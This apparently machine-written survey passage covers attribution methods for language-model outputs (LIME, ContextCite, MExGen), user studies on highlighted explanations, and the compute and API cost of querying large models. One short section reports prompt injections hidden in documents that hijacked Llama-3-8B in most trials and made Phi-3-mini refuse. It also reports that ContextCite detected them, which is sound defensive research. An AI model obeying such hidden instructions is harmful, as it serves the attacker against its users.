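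If the model's probabilities are unavailable, one can generate a new response to every masked input and measure how similar it is to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this by giving a model a short biography of Beyoncé and asking where she was born. The original answer is "She was born and raised in Houston". When the second sentence of the biography is removed, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity is 0.01. When only "and raised" is removed, it replies "She was born in Houston", and the similarity is 0.4. That answer is just as correct as the original, so the drop from 1 to 0.4 reflects the wording more than the substance.

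MExGen can use any of five functions to turn a new response into a number, all of them computed by small auxiliary models:

- the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text
- BERTScore, which matches the individual tokens of the two responses by their embeddings
- BARTScore, the average log-probability that an auxiliary language model gives the original response when the new one is its input
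- a close relative of BARTScore that uses a summarisation model
- the log-odds that one response logically implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this

Attribution scores from these functions correlate much more strongly with one another than with those from the log-probability. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, the rank correlation was 0.91 between embeddings and BERTScore, but only 0.58 between BERTScore and log-probability, and 0.43 between BARTScore and log-probability. On question answering, none of the five functions reached a correlation of 0.5 with the log-probability. Switching between one of these functions and the log-probability is therefore likely to change the ranking of the units noticeably.

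Similarity scores can still identify units that matter. In two comparisons, Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose units with BERTScore and measured how far the log-probability fell when they deleted those units. Their scores did better than those of a rival method that used log-probabilities throughout. They still recommend log-probabilities where possible, because scores based on them did well whichever measure they used for the test. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 percent thought BERTScore explained the summary better and 35 percent chose log-probability, but this is evidence only that the explanations seem plausible.

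Combining leave-one-out with a similarity score also hides words that work against the response, which would otherwise get negative scores. No response can be more similar to the original than the original itself, so removing a unit can only lower the cosine similarity or BERTScore or leave it unchanged. Log-probability still allows negative scores, because removing a misleading sentence can make the original response more probable.

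The main practical problem is that every query now requires generating a whole response, which for 100 tokens takes 100 forward passes instead of one. If the model samples tokens at random, the new response can differ from the original even when no part of the input is masked. Naudot et al. note that averaging several responses to each masked input makes the scores more stable, but this multiplies the number of generations. Monteiro Paes et al. and Vitale et al. instead have the model always choose the most probable token.

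gSMILE is the closest adaptation of LIME for cases where only a model's text output is available. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tests it on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. gSMILE keeps LIME's weighted linear regression but fits it to the distance between the response to each masked prompt and the original response. This distance is the least total movement, in embedding space, needed to turn the words of one text into the words of the other. gSMILE also weights the masked prompts by this kind of distance from the original prompt, instead of LIME's cosine distance. The evidence for its faithfulness is weak, because the paper correlates the quality of the scores with the models' published benchmark results, which doesn't test whether the scores for a given prompt match what the model did with it.

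### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite starts from a context (the documents in the prompt), a question and a response that the model has already given. It then works as follows:

1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Create n masked contexts by keeping each sentence with probability one half, independently of the others.
3. For each masked context, run the model once over the context, the question and the original response, and record the response's probability p.
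4. Convert each probability to its logit, log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear surrogate with Lasso and report its weights as the attribution scores.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit, which can take any value, because a linear surrogate can predict values outside a probability's range of 0 to 1. When a probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99, its logit rises from 2.2 to 4.6, while the log-probability rises only from −0.11 to −0.01. A long response has a tiny probability, so its logit and log-probability are almost equal.

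ContextCite differs most from LIME in its neighbourhood. It gives every masked context the same weight, which is the widest neighbourhood in the earlier table. A sentence's score therefore describes its effect when about half of the other sentences are missing, which may differ from its effect in the full context. In tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found more influential sentences with equal weights than with Kernel SHAP's weights, especially with few queries.

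ContextCite's main example is a response about the weather in Antarctica by Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The context had 98 sentences, and ContextCite used 32 queries, compared with LIME's default of 5,000. Two sentences were responsible for most of the response. When the surrogate's predictions were plotted against the true logits for randomly masked contexts, the points formed four clusters, depending on whether the context included both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both sentences lowered the logit by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear surrogate fitted well. Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 weights from 32 queries, but Lasso can find a good solution if most of the weights are zero.

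A reader often wants to know where one sentence of the response came from. The target score is then the probability of that sentence's tokens, given the masked context, the question and the earlier part of the response. Each forward pass gives a probability for every token in the response, so explaining a second sentence requires another Lasso fit but no new queries.

Removing parts of the context while keeping the response fixed can miss indirect sources. Suppose the response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, which stays in the response even when the passage that gives the year of birth is removed. That passage may therefore get almost no credit for the stated age. The problem grows when a model writes out long reasoning before its answer.

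Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with four other ways of scoring sentences, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Two consisted of questions about Wikipedia text and one of news articles to summarise. The alternatives were:

- leave-one-out
- attention, the weights with which the network draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones, averaged over the whole network
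- the size of the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to each sentence's tokens
- the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the statement to explain

One test was the deletion test, which removed the top one, three or five sentences. The other added up the scores of the sentences still present in each of several new, randomly masked contexts. It then checked whether these sums ranked the contexts in the same order as the true probabilities of the response. This is more lenient than R², because only the order has to be right.

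With 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both tests, and it improved further with up to 256. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, so good results on one model may not carry over to another. When the test removes a single sentence, no method can beat leave-one-out, because it chooses the sentence by measuring the same drop that the test measures. However, it needs a query for every sentence, or about 166 for an average article in the largest dataset.

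A more limited test on Llama-3-70B, again with 32 queries, also favoured ContextCite. The procedure does not depend on the size of the model, but only further tests can show whether a few sentences still account for most of a response from a model with trillions of parameters.

### Text that caused a statement and text that supports it

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, finding the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, finding text that supports it. When developers train or prompt a model to add citations to its answers, they usually want sources that support those answers. LIME and related methods measure what caused a statement, and text can cause a statement without supporting it, or the reverse.

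Like the misread sentence in the earlier example, a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document to hijack the model's response) causes statements that it doesn't support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried a published attack that succeeded against Llama-3-8B in 91 of 100 cases, and ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score in 90 of them.

ContextCite apparently failed in one test, where Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, that contained an injection designed to make it refuse. ContextCite gave the highest score to a different sentence, about a war protester who had set himself on fire. However, the model refused to summarise the article even without the injection.

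Text can also support a statement without having caused it. A document may say that Paris is the capital of France, but a model that learned this in training will give the same answer if that sentence is missing. The sentence then scores near zero even though it supports the answer.

The two kinds of attribution can be useful together. To check an answer, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that contributed most to it, then asked the same model whether the answer followed from those sentences. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, this method distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than asking the model to check the answer against the whole context. They used 256 queries per answer, eight times as many as in the Antarctica example.

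### MExGen and coarse-to-fine scoring

ContextCite scores all units at one level of detail. MExGen first scores whole sentences, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words, leaves the rest whole, and scores again. It rescales the sentence scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1, and splits a sentence if it is among the top k and its rescaled score reaches a chosen threshold. For DistilBART, Monteiro Paes and colleagues set k to 3 and the threshold to about one third. For larger summarisation models they split the top quarter of the sentences, and for question answering only the top sentence.

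The saving in queries can be large. For an article with 40 sentences of 20 words each, scoring every word by leave-one-out would take 801 queries. Scoring the sentences takes 41, and splitting the top three into words adds 60, because the scores of the other 37 sentences are already known. The total is 101.

MExGen can compute the scores by leave-one-out, by a local version of Shapley values, or by a variant of LIME called C-LIME. C-LIME sets the number of queries in proportion to the number of units. It never removes more than two or three units at once, so its neighbourhood is much narrower than LIME's and also narrower than ContextCite's.

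As with leave-one-out, the narrow neighbourhood makes repeated information a problem. If three sentences state the same fact and C-LIME removes at most two units, one copy always remains and all three sentences may score near zero. ContextCite removes all three in about one in eight masked contexts, or 4 of 32, so it may detect them. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate may fit poorly when many sentences contain the same information. Coarse-to-fine scoring can make the problem worse, because MExGen only scores the parts of sentences it has already selected. The risk is greatest for the larger models, where Monteiro Paes and colleagues selected sentences by leave-one-out alone.

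They evaluated MExGen by deleting the highest-scoring units until a fifth of the tokens were gone, plotting the fall in the target score, and computing the area under the curve. They compared it mainly with PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP that scores spans of tokens. PartitionSHAP had at least as many queries as MExGen. In the table below, higher is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable. XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail are collections of news articles to summarise, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages.

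| Dataset | Model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSUM | Flan-UL2 (20B) | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSUM | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Flan-UL2 (20B) | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |
| SQuAD | Flan-T5-Large | 62.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
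| SQuAD | Llama-3-8B | 56.4 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in every row except the one for Flan-UL2 on CNN/Daily Mail. The test favors MExGen, though, because it deletes at most a fifth of the text, so the shortened texts are close to the inputs MExGen uses to compute its scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP may catch up when more text is deleted, because it removes larger parts of the input when computing scores. They could compare C-LIME directly with ordinary LIME only for DistilBART on XSUM, where C-LIME did clearly better with the same units and number of queries.

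C-LIME used five to ten queries per unit at its finest level, while leave-one-out used one. Their results were nearly the same, so most of C-LIME's extra queries added very little on these tasks.

Asking the model which parts of the input mattered takes even less compute. Monteiro Paes and colleagues numbered the units of each article and had the model list the most important ones in order. For Granite-3.3 on XSUM, with log-probability as the target score, the model's list reached an area of 9.5, against 18.9 for C-LIME. For the larger DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/Daily Mail, with BARTScore, the list reached 13.5, the same as leave-one-out and close to C-LIME's 14.1. However, the list only ranks the units and doesn't score them.

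## Why highlighted words are easy to read and whether they help people

Software usually displays attribution scores by colouring the input. One colour marks units that raised the target score, another marks units that lowered it, and a stronger shade means a larger attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses flu from a patient's record. LIME marks "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can read this without knowing how the model works.

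### What makes the format intuitive

Highlighted words are easy to read because they are part of the text the reader already has in front of them. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose coloured text for a user study because readers would have to go back and forth between a separate chart and the text. The explanation is also short if the method limits the number of words, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed people six or ten words per document.

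Each score also seems to show what the model would have done without that word. Only leave-one-out scores measure exactly that. LIME scores and Shapley values can be quite different, as they were for "bad" in "not bad film", but the colours look the same whichever method produced them.

According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the main advantage of highlighted words is that readers can apply what they know about the subject. A doctor knows that a headache is a symptom of flu and that a patient's ID number is not. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the ID number happened to correlate strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. Someone who saw only the records and predictions would have trouble noticing this, but an ID number among the highlighted items would stand out.

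### The newsgroup classifier

LIME's best-known example is a classifier that sorted posts from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a standard machine-learning dataset, and the classifier was right on 94 percent of the held-out test posts. LIME's explanation for one post listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Deleting the message headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

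The held-out posts came from the same newsgroups as the training posts and had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal this fault. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore also tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject, where its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, not much better than guessing. They then trained a version on data from which they had removed many of the misleading words. Its accuracy was lower on the held-out posts, at 88.6 percent, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0 percent, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

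Many researchers had published classifiers for this dataset that would have failed in the same way. In a study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on these posts without noticing the problem.

### The experiments in the LIME paper

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether other people could find such faults. In the first experiment, crowd workers with no machine-learning expertise compared the two newsgroup classifiers on six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the one they expected to work better in the real world. The highlights came from either LIME or a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one, and the documents were either random or selected to cover many important words. Each of the four combinations had 100 people. All four groups were good at identifying the better classifier, and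 the group that saw LIME highlights on selected documents did best. No group worked without highlights, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the highlights helped.

In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten documents with ten highlighted words and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The experimenters retrained it without those words and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more people. A third round produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, even though the workers did not know those pages existed. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. When the documents were selected for coverage, the workers removed about 200 words over each sequence of three rounds, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those words.

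In the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to predict "wolf" whenever an image had snow or a light background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten images with LIME's highlights.

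| | Before highlights | After highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

There was no comparison group, so some of this change may have come from seeing the images and hearing the questions a second time. But the effect on the second measure is large enough that the highlights very probably helped.

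The conditions in all three experiments favoured LIME, though. The classifiers relied on cues that any reader would recognise as irrelevant, and people were looking for a fault or choosing between models, which is a different task from reading a single answer from a reasonably good model.

### Predicting a model's behaviour and deciding with its help

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They collected over 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates. One model classified the sentiment of film reviews, and another predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. In one version, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other, they saw an input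 with the model's output and predicted the output for an edited copy of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

With LIME, accuracy on the income records rose by 11 percentage points, give or take 9. On film reviews it rose by 1 point, give or take 10, from an average of 63 percent, though the test was too small to rule out a useful effect on text. One likely reason is that every income record has the same columns, so students can apply what they learn about one column to the next record, while the words highlighted in one review may never appear in another.

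Another limit is that LIME's scores describe what happens when words are removed, and contain no information about new words that replace them. The model classed one of the film reviews, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. The edited copy replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's output changed to negative. LIME had given tiny weights to all the words it chose from the original, so nothing suggested that these changes would matter.

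The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. On film reviews, LIME had the highest average rating of the five methods, 4.8 out of 7. But Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model better when they rated an explanation higher. This matters because much later research measures only ratings. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes several studies that have since extended the prediction test to language models. In one, by Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), explanations helped more on tasks that require a skill than on those that require knowledge.

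Bansal and colleagues, a separate group that included Ribeiro, tested whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI's help. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. On beer reviews, people working alone judged the sentiment correctly 82 percent of the time, and the AI did so 84 percent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. Those who also saw LIME's highlights reached 88 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Results were similar for book reviews and for law school admission questions, where an expert wrote the explanations.

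The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews, people with highlights did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, because they followed its advice more often. They did not do significantly better with highlights chosen by hand than with LIME's. On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by about 5 percent when the AI was wrong. People could easily spot most of its mistakes on those reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that this taught them to rely on it less.

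### Highlights and sources in language model answers

More recent experiments with language models show much the same pattern. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models tag the key facts in a question and the places in the answer that used them, so that each fact had the same colour in both. They asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the students saw the colours, and the others saw the same answers without them. The colours cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They also made students slightly better at accepting right answers but much worse at rejecting wrong ones.

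At these rates, the colours improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about three quarters of the time. Many models are that accurate, but a missed error may do much more harm than a needless check. Individual results varied widely. The gain when the model is right is small enough to be due to chance, but the loss when it is wrong probably isn't.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) used highlights as a warning. Their 192 participants answered difficult medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on half of them. One group saw words in red where the model's choice of word had been uncertain. This group agreed with the model 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for people who saw plain text, and was no more accurate. The warning seems to have made people agree with the model more, though the difference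 only just reached statistical significance. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not have this effect.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. Thirty percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. Correct judgements took 46 seconds on average with the article, 33 with the paragraphs and 25 with the written explanation. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people with the written explanation accepted far more answers, including wrong ones.

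The table compares the three studies. The percentages for Irons and colleagues are approximate and follow from their overall rates of accuracy and acceptance.

| Study | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain answer | 79% | 72% |
| | Answer with matching colours | 84% | 55% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Plain answer | 83% | 48% |
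| | Uncertain words in red | 89% | 43% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 74% |
| | Three matching paragraphs | 84% | 81% |
| | Written explanation | 98% | 40% |

The most encouraging result here is that the matching paragraphs saved time without making people more credulous, probably because readers still had to compare the answer with the source. For answers that summarised or combined several facts, accuracy was somewhat lower with the paragraphs than with the full article, though this difference could be due to chance. A method like ContextCite could also point readers to a few passages, but it would select passages that influenced the answer, which do not always support it.

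None of these three experiments used attribution scores. The language model chose the colours in the first, the red words in the second showed uncertainty about the output, and a search algorithm selected the paragraphs in the third. The experiments are good evidence about how people react to marked text and selected sources, but only indirect evidence about LIME.

Recent studies that did use attribution scores mostly measured people's opinions. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 people two explanations of a classifier that detects fake reviews. One highlighted words according to scores computed from inside the network. The other was a short text by a language model, based on cues that people in earlier interviews said they look for. Participants compared the two on six measures, each scored from −2 to 2, with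 positive numbers favouring the text. The averages ranged from 0.83 for mental effort to 1.33 for satisfaction, but most of the measures correlated so strongly that they amount to one general impression. Many participants found the highlights arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

The choice of units and the display also affect people's opinions of explanations. *CafGa* (2025) presents a tool that lets people group the words of a prompt into units before the program scores them. In 64 percent of comparisons, participants rated explanations with groupings made by people as the most helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents gave highlighted words in clinical trial reports average ratings between 1.6 and 2.3, depending partly on whether the display used bars, background colour or brightness.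 The model's predicted probability scored above 4. These highlights came from attention, which is a different kind of score from LIME's. Programmers were more positive about FeatureSHAP. Vitale and colleagues report that participants mostly considered its highlights both useful and faithful to the model, but people can't verify faithfulness by looking at a prompt and its output.

### Sensible highlights and surprising ones

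The main objection to highlighted words is that people may believe them because they look sensible, whether or not they show what the model relied on. If "superb" is highlighted in a positive review, the explanation looks right to anyone who has read the review, even if the model relied on the reviewer's name. Jacovi and Goldberg described this danger with their imagined judge.

There is some direct evidence that appearance affects trust. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports a small study of a tool that finds the source passages behind an answer. One of the eight users said that evidence with keywords matching the question and answer "feels more trustworthy". In *Trust Me on This* (2026), showing sources raised trust in factual and technical answers more than other explanations did, but trust did not always match the quality of the answers. *Evaluating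 the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one answer at a time trusted answers with unfaithful written explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that written explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

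Showing people the evidence against an answer might help them reject wrong answers. Palod and colleagues gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. People accepted about 54 percent of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58 percent when they also saw an argument for it, and 47 percent when they saw arguments on both sides. With 25 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. LIME's negative scores provide similar counter-evidence. But when Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words for both classes, people did no better overall than when they saw highlights for the predicted class alone.

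The best reply to the objection is that highlights have been most useful when they were surprising. Ribeiro and colleagues used them to discover that a classifier unexpectedly relied on words like "Posting" and "Host" to decide whether a post was about atheism, a problem its accuracy figure had hidden. Surprising highlights from ContextCite have also helped people find malicious instructions hidden in documents. Highlights like these give readers a reason to investigate, which they don't get from a sensible highlight that leaves their beliefs unchanged.

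This makes the complaints in the fake-review study harder to interpret. Real and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and Naveed and colleagues say that the highlighted words tend to reflect statistical correlations the classifier learned. If so, the highlights may have looked arbitrary because the classifier's reasons were arbitrary. The text that participants preferred may also have given them a more comfortable but less accurate picture of the classifier.

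The reply supports using highlights to look for faults across many outputs, but it does little for someone who sees one plausible highlight and wants to know whether to trust the answer. It also requires readers who know the subject well enough to be surprised by a strange highlight. Even then, the strangeness may come from the method instead of the model, as when LIME gave "film" a negative score that did not reflect the classifier's behavior. Deleting the word and running the model again is a quick first check, although the output may not change if other words carry the same information.

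## What one query to a very large model costs

The cost objection has three premises: each query to a large model is expensive, a reliable explanation needs many queries, and no cheaper method gives the same information.

In *PLEX*, Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) raise this objection to LIME and SHAP, but in their experiments they explain the outputs of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters. The models people usually worry about are thousands of times larger, so it makes sense to work out what a query costs at each size.

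### Counting the operations

Nearly all the work in a forward pass is multiplication and addition. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a model with P parameters performs about 2P operations per token and 2PT operations for T tokens. *AttriBoT* uses this estimate, which comes from earlier research on how language models improve with size. N queries on inputs of T tokens therefore take

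2 × P × T × N operations.

For an input of 2,000 tokens, which is about three pages of English, and N = 1,000, the model has to process two million tokens. To convert operations into time and money, the table below assumes that an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $3 an hour. That speed is about 40 percent of the H100's theoretical maximum of almost 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

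| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Operations for 1,000 queries | GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁶ | 80 seconds | $0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 37 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6 minutes | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 8 minutes | $0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 68 minutes | $3.38 |

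For a mixture-of-experts model, P counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V4 Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but needs only about an eighth of the operations. Using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters in the formula would overestimate the computation by a factor of 33. Palikhe and colleagues call token-level explanations impractical for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Their claim is stronger for a dense model like Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, than for DeepSeek-V3, which is larger but needs only about a tenth of the computation.

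By the same arithmetic, BERT needs very little compute. The sentences in Rahulamathavan and colleagues' training data average 30 words, or roughly 40 tokens. Running BERT on 5,000 masked copies of such a sentence takes about 4.4 × 10¹³ operations, or a tenth of a second of GPU time at the assumed speed. Real programs are slower because, with such a small model, they spend most of their time on work other than these operations.

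In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues waited under three seconds for an explanation of a random forest's prediction and about ten minutes for one from the Inception image network. Two servers with eight H100s each could run the 1,000 queries to Llama 3.1 405B in about four minutes, or 5,000 queries in 21 minutes, so the wait is of the same order as it was for a single image in 2016. The equipment is far more expensive, however, since the random forest ran on a laptop and sixteen H100s cost several hundred thousand dollars to buy.

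### Attention, memory, batching and deleted text

The formula is a rough estimate, and four things can make it wrong. Two of them raise the cost and two lower it.

The formula omits the work of attention, in which the network compares each token with every earlier one. This work grows with the square of the input's length. For a model with L layers and width w (the number of values that represent each token), it adds about 2LwT² operations to a forward pass. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so attention adds about 1 percent to the formula's figure at 2,000 tokens, 4 percent at 8,000 and 51 percent at 100,000. The omission hardly matters for a contract or a news article, but it does for a whole book.

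The formula also doesn't account for memory. The GPUs have to hold all the parameters, including those that a given token doesn't use. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which is more than ten 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. DeepSeek-V4 Pro would need twenty such GPUs even at one byte per parameter. A mixture-of-experts design therefore saves computation but not memory, and memory is usually the first obstacle for people who want to run the largest open models themselves. But anyone with enough GPUs to run one query can run a thousand on the same GPUs, given enough time.

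LIME is well suited to batching because it chooses all its masked inputs before running any of them. The inputs can go through the model in large batches or be spread over many machines. Large batches help because a GPU reaches a good fraction of its theoretical speed only when it processes many tokens at once. Through an API, a thousand requests can run in parallel and may take little longer than one, if the provider's rate limits allow it. Methods that use earlier results to choose later queries, such as MExGen with its coarse-to-fine scoring, have to work in rounds, though two or three rounds are still quick.

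Masked inputs are also shorter than the original if the method deletes text instead of replacing it with placeholders. With ContextCite or LIME's default sampling, T averages about half the length of the original, which halves the computation. The saving doesn't apply to the question, the instructions or any other text that stays in every query. Leave-one-out saves almost nothing, because with 100 units each masked input still contains 99.

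### What providers charge

Most people who use the largest models pay by the token instead of running the models on their own GPUs. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimate what LIME would cost such a customer. In their example, a developer wants to remove the least useful worked examples from a long prompt. To find them, the developer explains the model's output on 50 test inputs, using 1,000 queries for each. Liu and colleagues estimate that these 50,000 queries would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o.

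At $100 for about 50 explanations of 1,000 queries each, an explanation costs about $2 and a query about a fifth of a cent. GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens, so $100 pays for 40 million input tokens, or 800 per query. Output adds little to the cost of a classification task, since one token per query is enough. At $10 per million, 50,000 output tokens cost 50 cents.

How much a shorter prompt saves depends on how often the developer uses it. Liu and colleagues consider $100 prohibitive because they expect the developer to save far less than that. If removing half of the examples shortens the prompt by 400 tokens, every later call costs a tenth of a cent less. The savings then cover the $100 spent on explanations after 100,000 calls, which a popular product could make in a day but a small project may never reach.

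Their price list can also be used to check the formula. Within the Qwen 2.5 family of dense models, a million input tokens cost $0.07 for the 7-billion-parameter model and $0.56 for the 72-billion-parameter model, so about ten times the parameters cost eight times as much. Total size doesn't predict price well across different designs. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly ten times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 70B but only about half as many active ones, and it cost $0.27 compared with $0.88 for the Llama model.

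Some prices have since risen and others have fallen. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026). The mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, costs $0.15 and $0.60 off-peak and twice that during peak hours, according to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026).

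On 4 December, DeepSeek-V4 Pro cost $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, as overfeed.news reported in *DeepSeek cuts V4 Flash input price by 65.4%* (2026). Its price changes almost daily, and the input price had been $0.59 the day before.

The next table shows what three jobs cost at these prices, with 1,000 queries per explanation. It counts only input tokens and assumes every query is as long as the original input.

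| Model | Input price per million tokens | 50 explanations, 800 tokens each | One explanation, 2,000 tokens | One explanation, 8,000-token contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $320 | $16.00 | $64.00 |
| GPT-4o (Liu and colleagues' price) | $2.50 | $100 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $80 | $4.00 | $16.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | $0.89 | $36 | $1.78 | $7.12 |
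| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $6 | $0.30 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $4 | $0.20 | $0.80 |

The developer in Liu and colleagues' example would now pay about three times as much with the most capable models and a twenty-fifth as much with Luna. DeepSeek-V4 Pro is probably the most useful row for judging the argument about size, because it has 1.6 trillion parameters, a figure its owner publishes. Explaining its output for a three-page input costs less than two dollars. This is about four times the rent in the earlier table. The gap is plausible because real GPUs often stand idle and the companies that run them want a profit.

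### Discounts and surcharges

Few customers would need to pay the full $64 to explain an answer about a contract. OpenAI charges half price for batch requests, which suit customers who can wait for the results, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026). Random deletion also removes about half of the contract from the average query. The discount and the shorter queries together reduce the cost to about $16.

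Cached input has an even larger discount, but LIME can use little of it. A provider can store the intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same tokens. Astra's cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's costs $0.003, a fiftieth. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, because the stored results for each token depend on everything before it. If a method drops each sentence of the contract with probability one half, the provider can reuse the results for only one sentence of it on average.

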